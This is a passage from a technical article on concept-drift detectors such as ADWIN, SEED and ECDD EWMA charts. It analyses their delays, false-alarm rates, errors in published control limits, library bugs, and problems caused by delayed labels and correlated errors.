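- Optimistic ADWIN lets one thread add new results while another tests a copy of the window. If the test finds a change, the program replaces the window with the shortened copy and adds the results that arrived in the meantime. It was 274 times as fast as the original.

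Optimistic ADWIN finished testing a result less than 15 microseconds after it arrived. However, the speed tests used constant values, so no cuts occurred and the program never had to replace the window. Grulich and colleagues argue that cuts are rare in real streams, which is reasonable for most streams but less so for one that drifts constantly.

The simplest way to speed up ADWIN is to test less often. If tests after every example take up 97.8% of the running time, testing once every 32 examples makes the program about 19 times as fast and delays the alarm by at most 31 examples. The Python libraries Menelaus and Frouros (*ADWINConfig*) both test every 32 examples by default. The delay matters mostly for large changes. A reversal of the labels is detectable after 14 examples, but the next test may come up to 31 examples later.

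Another approach is to limit the window's size. MOA suggests a maximum, so that memory cannot grow indefinitely on a stream without drift. *Optimizing ADWIN for Steady Streams* (Moharram, Awad and El-Kafrawy, 2022) presents ADWIN++, which drops buckets adaptively to control the window's size. It used about 80% less memory and detected drift in less time, with the same detection accuracy. The memory saving matters little for one detector that needs about three kilobytes, but it could matter for a program with thousands of detectors, such as a decision tree with one at every node.

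SEED, which David Tse Jung Huang and colleagues introduced in 2014, stores results in blocks and treats every boundary between blocks as a possible change point. To reduce the number of tests, it merges neighbouring blocks whose averages are nearly the same. ADWIN merges blocks by age alone, so an old boundary disappears even if the error rate changed there. SEED tends to keep such a boundary because the blocks on either side of it differ.

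According to CapyMOA's *SEED*, the default block has 32 examples and the threshold follows ADWIN's, with δ = 0.05. SEED is harder to set up than ADWIN because merging has three more settings, which are a base tolerance, a factor by which it grows, and the interval between merges. In the page's example, the data change at position 999 and SEED raises alarms at 1023 and 1343, so one change produces two alarms, as with ADWIN. To reduce false alarms, Chen extended SEED to predict when the next drift will come from the intervals between earlier ones.

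### Later theory: how good is the window's average?

Komiyama and colleagues repaired the proof by bounding the error of every possible window. A stream of T results contains at most T² windows, so a very small risk for each one is enough, and they set δ = 1/T³. On a stationary stream, the probability that ADWIN ever shrinks the window is then at most 2/T. This bound covers the whole stream, unlike the 2007 theorem.

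This threshold, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n0)) and √(ln(1/δ)/(2n1)), detects changes slowly. In a stream of 200,000 results, it takes about 2,450 examples to detect the jump in error rate from 10% to 20% after a quiet period of 100,000, which is slower than DDM. After a quiet period of 1,000, it never detects the jump. The user also has to know the stream's length in advance.

Their main results concern the window's average as an estimate of the current error rate. They add up its distance from the true rate over all T steps:

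- On a stationary stream, the expected total is at most √(6T ln T) + 1. For T = 100,000 this is about 2,630, or an average distance of 2.6 percentage points.
- With M abrupt changes, the total grows roughly as √(MT), whatever the size of the changes.
- If the true rate moves by at most b per step, the average distance is roughly b^(1/3).

The result for abrupt changes holds even though ADWIN misses small changes altogether, because a change too small to detect does little harm to the average. If the old results distorted the average badly, the two parts of the window would differ enough to trigger a cut. This fits the running example, where the several hundred old results that remain become harmless as new ones accumulate.

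A similar argument applies to gradual drift. If the error rate rises by b = one millionth per example, the window grows to about b^(−2/3), or 10,000 results, ignoring constants and logarithms. Across that window the rate rises by 0.01, which is about the size of the random error in an average of 10,000 results. ADWIN therefore finds a sensible window length without needing the speed of the drift as an input.

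These results don't show how soon an alarm follows a change. They support using ADWIN to track the current error rate more than using it to raise alarms.

Komiyama and colleagues applied ADWIN to bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as which advertisement to show. Most methods for payoffs that change over time keep trying every option at regular intervals, and these trials are wasted if nothing changes. Their algorithm instead runs an ADWIN-style test on each option and restarts everything when any test finds a change. It performs as well as the best methods on stationary problems, and nearly as well as possible on changing ones if all the options change together. That condition is more likely to hold for factory sensors, where one fault affects many readings, than for advertisements, whose popularity can change one at a time.

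### Inputs, direction and defaults

Both thresholds assume values between 0 and 1. A classifier's stream of 0/1 errors already fits this range, but a regression model's errors have to be rescaled first. ADWIN also compares only averages. This is enough for a stream of 0s and 1s, where the average determines the spread. However, ADWIN would miss a change in a regression model's errors from a constant 0.5 to an even mixture of 0 and 1, which has the same average.

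The thresholds also assume independent results. MOA calls this assumption "admittedly dubious, or patently false" for many streams, and gives the example of a fault in one component that causes a burst of faults in related ones. Such a burst can look like drift to ADWIN because it raises the average of the newer part of the window.

ADWIN reacts to the absolute difference between the averages, so it also raises an alarm when errors become less frequent. If a learner's error rate falls from 40% to 10% after 200 examples, the alarm comes about 116 examples later. Dropping the old results helps, because the window's average then reflects the improved model, but the alarm carries the same risk as in a two-sided Page-Hinkley test. SeqDrift2, by Pears and colleagues, avoids this by dropping the old results without raising an alarm when the newer average is lower. Adding this check to ADWIN would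 take one line of code.

ADWIN's test is symmetric, so it works the same whether 1 stands for an error or a correct prediction. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN* uses 1 for a correct prediction, while the same library's EDDM uses 1 for an error. Swapping the two encodings breaks EDDM but does not affect ADWIN, unless the user adds a check for the direction of the change.

Default settings affect the results more. Menelaus and Frouros set δ to 0.002, but an R version from CEFET-RJ DAL, a Brazilian research group, uses 0.00002. The smaller value lengthens the delays in the running example from 450 and 280 examples to about 1,050 and 420. The setting called m in Frouros is the number of buckets of each size, not the m in the formula for eps_cut.

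## EWMA control charts: comparing a recent average with a long-run one

ADWIN tests for change at many time scales, while an EWMA chart uses a single scale that the user fixes in advance. The chart keeps two averages of the error stream. One gives most of its weight to the latest results, and the other weights every result since the last reset equally. The chart raises an alarm when the recent average rises too far above the long-run one.

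Roberts published the EWMA chart in 1959 under the name "geometric moving average", because the weight of each result shrinks by a constant factor as the result ages. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, it responds faster to a shift than Shewhart's chart because it also uses earlier data. *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013) credits Lucas and Saccucci with showing in 1990 that it can be as powerful as a cumulative sum for detecting a shift in the mean of normally distributed noise. A classifier's errors are 0s and 1s, which are far from normally distributed when errors are rare, so it is harder to choose a threshold.

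Ross and colleagues adapted the chart to classifiers in their 2012 paper and named the result ECDD (EWMA for Concept Drift Detection). They started from an earlier chart for 0s and 1s that requires the user to know the normal error rate. ECDD estimates that rate from the stream. After the t-th prediction since the reset, it goes through these steps:

1. It updates p̂, the mean of all entries in the error stream so far.
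2. It updates the recent average, Z_t = (1 − λ)Z_(t−1) + λx_t, where x_t is the latest entry and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The paper uses λ = 0.2.
3. It computes the standard deviation that Z_t would have without drift, σ_Z = √(p̂(1 − p̂) × λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)^(2t))).
4. It works out the control limit L_t, a multiplier that depends on p̂.
5. If Z_t > p̂ + L_t σ_Z, it raises the alarm.
6. If Z_t > p̂ + 0.5 L_t σ_Z, it has reached the warning level.

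The last factor in σ_Z corrects for the small number of results at the start. With λ = 0.2, it is within about 1% of 1 after ten results. The latest result has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128. Once the factor is close to 1, the variance of Z_t is about λ/(2 − λ) = 1/9 of the variance of a single result, the same as for a plain average of nine results.

### Three errors in a row

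For a classifier with a 10% error rate, σ_Z is √(0.09/9) = 0.1. At this error rate, the paper gives a limit of 3.36 for an ARL0 of 400, so the alarm line is 0.1 + 3.36 × 0.1 = 0.436. If Z_t is at its average of 0.1 and three errors follow in a row, it rises to 0.28, 0.424 and 0.539, and the third error sets off the alarm. Three errors in a row would do so even if Z_t started at zero. Three errors within five predictions are also enough if the last two are adjacent.

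The expected path can't be used to calculate the delay here. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the expected value of Z_t approaches 0.2, far below the alarm limit of 0.436, so an alarm depends on several errors falling close together by chance. Such clusters become more common as the error rate rises. The average waiting times below account for the random gaps between errors, with p̂ held at 10%. The ADWIN column repeats the delays on the expected path after 100,000 quiet examples.

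| Error rate goes from 10% to | EWMA chart, mean wait for an alarm | ADWIN, delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | about 270 | – |
| 12% | about 160 | 5,100 |
| 20% | about 40 | 280 |
| 90% | about 3 | 14 |

The first row changes how the chart's apparent lead in every row should be read, because the chart would raise a false alarm about every 270 examples even if the classifier never drifted. In the running example with n = 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm before the change is about 97%, and with n = 100,000 there would be around 370 of them. By contrast, Pears and colleagues counted about four false alarms for ADWIN on 200,000 examples at this error rate, with a fairly lenient δ.

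The 12% row shows the chart's weakness. An alarm takes 160 examples on average and would take only 1.7 times as long without any change, so it is poor evidence of drift. Meanwhile, p̂ slowly rises towards 12%, and the alarm line rises with it. A jump to 90% is much easier to detect, because three errors in a row are then usual.

The chart needs a longer memory to detect small lasting changes. If the limit is three standard deviations and the expected value of Z_t must reach it, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires a memory of 81 examples (λ = 0.024), and detecting a rise from 10% to 12% requires about 2,000. The usual values of λ are much higher. Ross and colleagues cite a range of 0.1 to 0.3, and *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) gives 0.15 to 0.25. *Continuous monitoring for changepoints in data streams using adaptive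 estimation* points out that users choose such settings for one size of change, while a stream is likely to contain several.

In this example, the warning level, set at half the limit, is 0.268. Two errors a few predictions apart are enough to reach it, and when nothing has changed, about four in ten errors push Z_t over it. One correct prediction is often enough to bring Z_t back down, and the system then discards the stored examples, so the store stays small. Ross and colleagues say that in practice it needs to hold fewer than ten examples, which suits a detector that reacts to large jumps within a few predictions. They chose the factor of one half after experiments and call it slightly arbitrary.

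### A limit for every error rate

The shape of Z_t's distribution depends on the classifier's error rate. If the distribution were always normal, one value of L would give the same ARL0 for every classifier. At an error rate of 1%, however, Z_t is close to zero most of the time and jumps by almost 0.2 at each error, which is nearly six standard deviations. At 50%, the distribution is close to symmetric and extreme values are much rarer. A fixed L would therefore produce many more false alarms for accurate classifiers than for poor ones.

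The paper's main contribution is a way to vary L so that ARL0 stays at the value the user chose. For a given L and error rate, one can estimate ARL0 by simulating many streams without drift and averaging the time to a false alarm. Finding the L that gives an ARL0 of, say, 400 means repeating the simulation with different values of L. That is too slow to do after every prediction, which is how often p̂ changes.

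Ross and colleagues therefore do the slow part once, in advance. They find the right L for a range of error rates from 1% upwards, then fit a degree-seven polynomial that gives L as a function of the error rate. The running detector only has to put p̂ into the polynomial, which takes a few multiplications. If errors are independent, L depends only on the error rate, so the same polynomial works for every classifier and stream. They borrowed the idea from earlier work on cumulative sum charts.

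None of the four detectors described so far offers this. The paper also shows how hard it is to add false-alarm control to a method afterwards. One rival method in its experiments, a paired classifier, has a window size and a threshold to set. The settings that gave it an ARL0 of 600 on one artificial stream gave only 285 on another with the same learner.

### The printed limits are wrong

The paper prints polynomials for three values of ARL0, all with λ = 0.2:

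- ARL0 = 100: L = 2.76 − 6.23p + 18.12p³ − 312.45p⁵ + 1002.18p⁷
- ARL0 = 400: L = 3.97 − 6.56p + 48.73p³ − 330.13p⁵ + 848.18p⁷
- ARL0 = 1,000: L = 1.17 + 7.56p − 21.24p³ + 112.12p⁵ − 987.23p⁷

Fewer false alarms require a higher limit, so L should increase from left to right in each row of this table:

| Error rate | L for ARL0 = 100 | L for ARL0 = 400 | L for ARL0 = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.70 | 3.90 | 1.25 |
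| 5% | 2.45 | 3.65 | 1.55 |
| 10% | 2.15 | 3.36 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.57 | 2.95 | 2.54 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 2.70 | 2.92 |
| 40% | −0.13 | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| 50% | −0.02 | 3.09 | −1.91 |

It does so only at 30%. At error rates of 10% and below, the polynomial for 1,000 gives the lowest limit of the three. A negative limit puts the alarm line below the classifier's normal error rate, so the chart would raise alarms almost continuously. At 50%, the polynomial for 400 puts the alarm line at 1.015, which makes an alarm impossible because Z_t can never exceed 1.

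The polynomial for an ARL0 of 400 looks the most sensible, but it does not achieve 400 either. Under the calculation used for the waiting times, with a known and constant error rate, it gives a false alarm about every 270 examples at error rates of 10% and 20%, and about every 200 at 5%. At 1% the alarm line is 0.14, so every error sets off an alarm and ARL0 is 100. At a 10% error rate, the polynomials for 100 and 1,000 give false alarms about every 50 and 40 examples. A limit of 4 at this error rate gives an ARL0 of about 800, so the correct limit for 1,000 must be a little above 4, more than twice the printed one.

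The formulas for the standard deviation contain two further mistakes. The summary of the algorithm gives the standard deviation of one entry as p̂(1 − p̂), without the square root. At a 10% error rate this is 0.09 instead of 0.3, which lowers the alarm line from 0.436 to 0.201. Any error within 24 examples of the previous one then triggers an alarm. The main text includes the square root but has σ_Z squared on the left side of the equation. Following that equation literally means taking a second square root, which raises the alarm line to 1.16, a value Z_t cannot reach. Khan and Sadaoui repeat this mistake in their 2026 review.

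*Erratum to “Exponentially weighted moving average charts for detecting concept drift”* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) is a one-page correction published in the same journal later that year. The Dutch national library's record of the erratum does not describe the correction. The version of the paper posted online on 25 December 2012 still has the coefficients and formulas above, so anyone who uses it should simulate the limits again.

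### What the libraries run

*Adapted EWMA for Concept Drift Detection (ECDD) method*, the version in the R package heimdall, includes the missing square root and copies all but one of the printed coefficients. The last coefficient in the polynomial for an ARL0 of 400 is 987.23 instead of 848.18, probably copied from the line for 1,000. The wrong coefficient hardly changes the limit at a 10% error rate but raises it from 3.09 to 4.18 at 50%. The program uses the polynomial for 1,000 for any requested ARL0 between 401 and 1,000. A user who asks for 1,000 in the hope of fewer alarms would therefore get a lower limit at a 10% error rate than one who asks for 100.

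The same code has a worse fault in the line that updates the running mean. The line should add (x − p̂)/t to the old mean, but it stores (x − p̂)/t alone. The stored mean is therefore close to zero whatever the error rate, and so is the alarm line. Testing starts with the 31st example, and the detector raises an alarm then if the stream has contained even one error. This repeats after each reset. The code was adapted from Frouros. Because the alarms every 31 examples come from this bug, they are not evidence of how ECDD performs.

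Other libraries give the user less control than the paper describes. Frouros' *ECDDWTConfig* has a setting for ARL0, with a default of 400, and sets the warning level to half the limit. CapyMOA's *EWMAChart* lets the user set only λ and the number of examples before testing starts. The version in Haug (2022), *change_detection.tornado.ewma*, has the same two settings, whose descriptions are still to be written, plus an option to reset after an alarm. Neither CapyMOA's version nor Haug's lets the user choose ARL0, although ECDD was designed to make that choice possible.

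The example in CapyMOA's documentation gives a hint about its control limit. The detector receives 999 random 0s and 1s, half of them 1s on average, followed by whole numbers from 4 to 7, and the only alarm comes at the first of the larger numbers. The printed polynomials for 100 and 1,000 would have produced false alarms much earlier. The result fits the polynomial for 400, which makes alarms impossible or very rare at a 50% error rate, so the example shows little about false alarms.

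### Two ways to avoid the polynomials

Controlling ARL0 is a good idea even if the published version fails. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) uses a different method to control it. Like ADWIN, its detector considers every split of the results into an older and a newer part. For each split, it uses Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely the observed division of errors between the two parts would be if the error rate had not changed. Given the total number of errors, this probability can be found by counting arrangements and does not depend on the true error rate. After some smoothing, the detector compares the strongest evidence of change from any split with a threshold.

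The researchers found the thresholds by simulating a million streams of 2,000 results with an error rate of 50%, the case with the most false alarms. At other error rates the detector should then be cautious, and they checked by how much. Set to an ARL0 of 500, with a smoothing weight of 0.1, it achieved these averages:

| Error rate | ARL0 achieved |
|---|---|
| 1% | 971 |
| 5% | 622 |
| 10% | 589 |
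| 20% | 512 |
| 50% | 500 |

The 2012 paper on ECDD contains no such check. In simulations, the Fisher detector performed about as well as a cumulative sum test that is given the error rates before and after the change. It computes a statistic for many splits, so it needs more computation per example than ECDD, although its designers describe an efficient way to do this.

HDDM_W, the weighted variant of the Hoeffding-based detectors, applies McDiarmid's inequality to the EWMA statistic, according to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_W*. This inequality extends Hoeffding's to functions such as weighted averages and gives a formula for the threshold, so no simulation is needed. The default λ is 0.05, which gives a memory of 39 examples, and the default error probabilities are 0.001 for an alarm and 0.005 for a warning.

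Like Hoeffding's bound, the bound in HDDM_W doesn't account for how little an accurate classifier's errors vary. With the default settings, the recent average must exceed the older one by at least √(ln(1/0.001)/(2 × 39)) = 0.30 to signal drift, but the true gap in the running example is 0.1. HDDM_W did very well on Pesaranghader's SINE1 streams, but the labels reverse in those streams, which makes the gap much larger. By default, HDDM_W also monitors decreases in the error rate, so a user who wants alarms only for worse performance has to switch that off.

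### The 2012 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested ECDD on short artificial streams, 100 or 400 examples long, with one abrupt change halfway through. In GAUSS, the two classes are overlapping clouds of points, one wider than the other. In SINE, a curve separates them. In both, the classes swap labels at the change. The researchers generated 10,000 streams of each kind and ran ECDD on them with two learners: linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates classes with a straight line, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the three closest earlier examples.

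The table shows average accuracy with every detector set to an ARL0 of 600. The paired classifier compares the main model with one trained only on recent examples, and SPRT is based on the sequential probability ratio test.

| | GAUSS, change at 50 | GAUSS, change at 200 | SINE, change at 50 | SINE, change at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA alone | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LDA, ECDD | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
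| LDA, ECDD with warning | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| LDA, paired classifier | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| LDA, SPRT | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Nearest neighbour alone | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Nearest neighbour, ECDD with warning | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Any of the detectors is far better than none, and they differ from one another by at most a few hundredths. Ross and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁵ for these differences, but with 10,000 streams even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The warning level adds about 0.01, as expected from a handful of stored examples.

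Tying with its two rivals is a respectable result for ECDD, because the researchers had to tune the rivals separately for each stream and learner to reach the target ARL0. The tie isn't evidence about small changes, though, because every change in these streams reverses the labels, and the chart needs only about three examples to detect a reversal. The paper's test of λ has the same limitation. Accuracy for SINE with the change at 200 was 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 with λ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The researchers conclude that the choice of λ is not critical, but almost any λ would work when the labels reverse. When they made the labels reverse gradually, ECDD still roughly matched SPRT.

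The choice of ARL0 had a larger effect. As on SINE, a low setting helped when the change came early. With LDA on GAUSS and a change at 50, lowering ARL0 from 600 to 100 raised ECDD's accuracy from 0.59 to 0.63, but with a change at 200 the accuracy was 0.71 either way. Ross and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate should match how often the stream changes. A system that expects a change every hundred examples can tolerate frequent false alarms, since each one discards a model that would soon have been useless anyway. If concepts last for a hundred thousand examples, the ARL0 has to be far higher than any the paper used, and the chart's limit would have to rise too. The paper gives polynomials for calculating the limit only for ARL0 values up to 1,000, and none for the 600 used in its own experiments.

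They also ran the detectors on two real datasets. The first was the New South Wales electricity data, with only the demand in two states as inputs. The second had 17,076 image patches from colonoscopy videos, each labelled as containing tumour or not.

| | Electricity | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| LDA alone | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| LDA with any of the three detectors | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbour alone | 0.73 | 0.89 |
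| Nearest neighbour with any of the three detectors | 0.88 | 0.90 |

All three detectors reached the same accuracy, but only after the researchers tried many settings for each and kept the best. For ECDD the best ARL0 was 100, the lowest they tried, and raising it to 1,000 lowered accuracy by about 0.01. Ross and colleagues infer that both datasets change often. Another explanation is that frequent restarts help whenever neighbouring examples tend to share a label, whether or not anything has drifted. Neighbouring examples are likely to share a label when they are electricity prices recorded every half hour or patches from the same video frame. The researchers themselves say that their model ignores such correlation in the electricity data.

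## When labels are late or missing and errors are not independent

The delays and false-alarm rates calculated so far assume that each label arrives before the next prediction and that errors are independent. Retraining after every alarm also assumes that a rise in errors means the rule has changed. Real streams often break these assumptions, and the resulting problems differ by detector.

### Late and scarce labels

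A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when the customer disputes it. If every label arrives d predictions late, the detector receives the same 0s and 1s in the same order, so each alarm comes d predictions later. Oda measured this on a monitor that compares windows of inputs and labels. The monitor detected real drift after 1,300 examples with immediate labels, 2,300 with a delay of 1,000, and 3,300 with a delay of 2,000. In the running example, every 1,000 predictions of label delay adds about 100 mistakes.

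Late labels also complicate the reset. When the system replaces its model, the labels for the old model's last d predictions have not yet arrived. If the detector counts them, it estimates the new model's normal error rate partly from the old model's mistakes. The estimate is then too high, so DDM and Page-Hinkley react slowly to the next drift. The system can avoid this by recording which model made each prediction and ignoring the old model's results, but then the detector receives no results for the first d predictions after each alarm.

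Often nobody has time to label every prediction. If people label a random tenth of them, DDM's delay of 239 labelled examples becomes about 2,400 predictions. The delay does not always grow tenfold, because the quiet period also contains fewer labels. The table gives the delays when the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 100,000 predictions. These are delays on the expected path, except for the EWMA chart, whose figures are average waits.

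| Predictions between change and alarm | All labelled | One in ten labelled |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 1,936 | 6,400 |
| EDDM | 18,600 | 18,600 |
| Page-Hinkley | 530 | 5,400 |
| ADWIN | 280 | 2,850 |
| EWMA chart | 40 | 400 |

When only one label in ten arrives, the delays of Page-Hinkley, ADWIN and the EWMA chart grow tenfold, because these detectors need about the same number of labels after any long quiet period. The number of labels DDM needs grows with the square root of the number of earlier results, which falls from 100,000 to 10,000, so its delay only roughly triples. The number EDDM needs is proportional to the number of earlier results, so it needs a tenth as many labels and its delay stays the same.

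False alarms also become ten times rarer per prediction, so the designer can use a more sensitive setting. At a 10% error rate and without forgetting, Page-Hinkley's default threshold of 50 gives a false alarm about every 450,000 results, which is now every 4.5 million predictions. Lowering the threshold to about 30 brings the interval back to 450,000 predictions and cuts the detection delay from 5,400 predictions to about 3,300.

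Another remedy is to label more predictions once the detector signals possible drift. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, reports that strategies of this kind improved accuracy on four of five benchmark streams. DDM's warning could serve as the signal. If the change comes after 1,000 labelled results, the warning comes 106 labels later and the alarm another 133 labels after that. If people label a tenth of the predictions before the warning and all of them after it, the alarm comes about 1,200 predictions after the change instead of 2,400. However, chance alone often triggers the warning, and each false warning would use up part of the labelling budget.

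The number of drifts in a stream does not reliably predict how much harm late labels will do. *When Does Oversampling Help* (2026) ran ADWIN on a decision tree's errors on several real streams. ADWIN raised 64 alarms on KDD Cup, a stream of network connections, yet most learning methods still performed well there with late labels because each drift was small. The paper notes that ADWIN registers any shift in the errors, including shifts that stale labels would not make worse.

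### Labels that depend on the decision

A random tenth of the labels is a small but representative sample, whereas many systems receive labels only after certain decisions. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Its error stream therefore contains bad loans that the classifier approved but never good applicants that it rejected. If drift makes the classifier reject many more good applicants, the recorded error rate may not change. A team that investigates only flagged payments has the opposite problem, because it finds the false alarms but not the fraud that the classifier missed.

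Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, measured this bias on 284,807 real card payments. They assumed that every approved payment eventually gets a label and that investigators check only 10% of the flagged ones. Over 15 runs, the estimate of recall (the share of fraud that the classifier catches) from labelled payments was 43 percentage points too low, because most of the fraud it caught never received a label. The estimate of specificity (the share of legitimate payments that it approves) was 22 points too high.

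By their figures, the classifier flagged about 26% of payments, nearly all of them wrongly, so its true error rate was about 26%, but the labelled payments would show an error rate of about 3.4%. A constant bias would do little harm, since detectors respond to changes, but this bias varies with the share of payments flagged. If the classifier began to flag 36% of payments, its true error rate would rise by ten points and the rate among labelled payments by only two.

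If the labelling probabilities are known, a system can correct the bias by weighting, so that each flagged payment that investigators check counts as ten. This brought the bias in recall below half a percentage point in the same experiment. The researchers knew the exact probabilities because they had simulated the checks. In a separate artificial test with wrong probabilities, the bias was 23 points.

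The five detectors also work poorly with weighting. ADWIN's thresholds assume values between 0 and 1, EDDM counts the distance between errors and cannot use a weight, and five or six checked errors in quick succession would take Page-Hinkley past its threshold of 50.

Prati and de Faria's method fills in each missing label with the classifier's probabilities, after recalibrating them on the labels that have arrived. On the card payments, its bias in recall was one point without label delay and 14 points with an average delay of 300 payments. The method is weakest just after real drift, when the calibration still reflects labels from before the drift.

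Labels can also arrive sooner for one class than another. Suppose that a tenth of payments are fraudulent and that the classifier misses 55% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. If legitimate payments get their labels at once and fraudulent ones 1,000 predictions later, the observed error rate starts at 5% and then rises to 10%, although neither the payments nor the classifier has changed. If errors arrive at exactly their expected rates, DDM raises a false alarm about 380 labels after the first fraud labels arrive. If the detector ignores the old model's results after a reset, the same thing happens after every alarm.

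### What detectors without labels can and cannot see

When labels take weeks, a system can monitor the inputs or the classifier's predictions instead of its errors. Sadeghian and colleagues compute accuracy statistics up to the latest prediction with a label, and input statistics up to the present. In Oda's test of delayed labels, the input-only part of the monitor detected virtual drift as quickly as it did without the delay.

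Such detectors miss any real drift that leaves the input distribution unchanged. When the property reader from the first section buys a house, the same kinds of articles keep arriving and only their relevance changes. A fixed classifier's predictions depend only on the inputs, so their distribution also stays the same, and no statistic computed from the inputs or predictions can reveal the change. Oda's benchmark included one detector of this kind, D3, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and it missed every change of this type.

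Input monitors also raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several of them daily for 30 days on data without drift. The population stability index, an industry measure that compares two histograms, raised an alarm nearly every day when it had fewer than about 200 samples. A correction for repeated testing reduced the false alarms of the statistical tests but made them less sensitive. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions at their point of greatest difference, had the best balance between false alarms and sensitivity.

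*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) uses control charts, the approach behind DDM, to detect drift without labels. The method, developed at American Express, detected more drifts than earlier ones under the same limits on computation.

Some researchers give DDM pseudo-labels, which are labels that an algorithm guesses. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) did this to compare DDM with label-free methods on a wireless dataset, where DDM scored below the best two. With pseudo-labels, DDM tracks how often the classifier's predictions differ from the guessed labels, and that rate can stay constant while both become wrong.

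### Errors that come in bursts

Errors often cluster, for example when a faulty sensor spoils a run of readings. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of its predictions overall, but on 55% of those that follow an error and 5% of those that follow a correct prediction. The correlation between consecutive results (the lag-one correlation) is then 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional step between results. The errors come in runs of 2.2 on average.

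The average of n independent results has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one result. If the results are correlated, the variance of a long average is σ²/n multiplied by 1 + 2(ρ1 + ρ2 + …), where ρd is the correlation between results d steps apart. Here the correlations sum to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so the variance is three times as large. Whenever the correlation shrinks by the same factor ρ at each step, the multiplier is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

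The standard deviation is then √3 = 1.73 times what the formulas assume, so DDM's limit of three standard deviations is really about 1.7. The safety margin is smaller still, because a rise of about two standard deviations is enough to trigger DDM when errors are independent, and clustering cuts this to 1.2. The other four detectors lose protection too:

| At a 10% error rate | Independent errors | Lag-one correlation 0.5 |
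|---|---|---|
| DDM: rise needed for an alarm, in true standard deviations | 2 | 1.2 |
| EDDM: standard error of its statistic after 30 errors | 22% | 31% |
| Page-Hinkley: ARL0, default threshold, no forgetting | 450,000 | 19,000 |
| ADWIN: threshold with 280 new results, in true standard errors | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| EWMA chart: ARL0 | 270 | at most 70 |

Clustered errors make EDDM's standard deviation less reliable because they produce many distances of 1 and a few very long ones. The EWMA chart is the most vulnerable because three errors in a row always trigger an alarm. An error has a 1% chance of being followed by two more when errors are independent, but a 30% chance here. ADWIN keeps the largest margin, but it compares dozens of splits at every test, and each now has a higher risk of a false alarm.

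The effect on real streams can be much larger than in this example, or very small. Prati and de Faria trained a classifier once, on an early part of each stream, and measured the variance of a fading average of its later errors. The multiplier was 8.8 on the New South Wales electricity data and 1.04 on Airlines, a stream of flights labelled by whether they were delayed. With a multiplier of 8.8, DDM's three standard deviations are only about one actual standard deviation, and Page-Hinkley's ARL0 at a 10% error rate falls to about 4,000.

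Using only the correlation between neighbouring results can badly understate the effect of dependence. For the electricity classifier's results on one class, the formula (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), adjusted for fading, gave a multiplier of 5.3, but the measured multiplier was 20.8. The correlations on that stream decay much more slowly than the formula assumes.

Labels are also correlated on many benchmark streams. In *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, de Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues measured how strongly each label depends on the previous one, on a scale from 0 (no dependence) to 1. They found 0.7 for the electricity data, 0.85 for Forest Covertype and 0.15 for Airlines. Correlated labels don't always produce correlated errors, since a good classifier may follow the pattern, but the two measures agree on the electricity data and Airlines.

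### Remedies for dependent errors

The most direct remedy is to estimate the multiplier and widen the limits. In the example, raising Page-Hinkley's threshold from 50 to about 121 restores its ARL0 of 450,000 but increases its delay after a long quiet period from 530 examples to about 1,280. For ADWIN, multiplying the variance in the threshold by three increases the delay from 280 examples to about 630.

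*A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) tested a changepoint detector on correlated sensor noise, where the unadjusted version always raised an alarm. Including the correlation in the variance estimate restored the detector's power, unless the change was small or the correlation strong.

Prati and de Faria had less success on real data. Their detector tracks accuracy separately for each class, and on the electricity data in its original order it raised a false alarm in 99% of runs. Dividing its statistic by the square root of the multiplier cut this to between 22% and 25%, but the chance of detecting a drift they had added fell from over 90% to between 9% and 29%. This correction also used a multiplier estimated from the whole stream, which a running system would not have. With an estimate from the first 600 examples,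 the detector still raised false alarms in more than half of the runs. Prati and de Faria attribute the remaining alarms to drift already in the data, which they could not separate from correlation.

Quality engineers have long used a different method, as the works cited in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) show. They predict each measurement from earlier ones and run the chart on the residuals (the prediction errors), which are no longer correlated. In the example, the residual is the result minus 0.05 if the previous prediction was correct and the result minus 0.55 if it was wrong.

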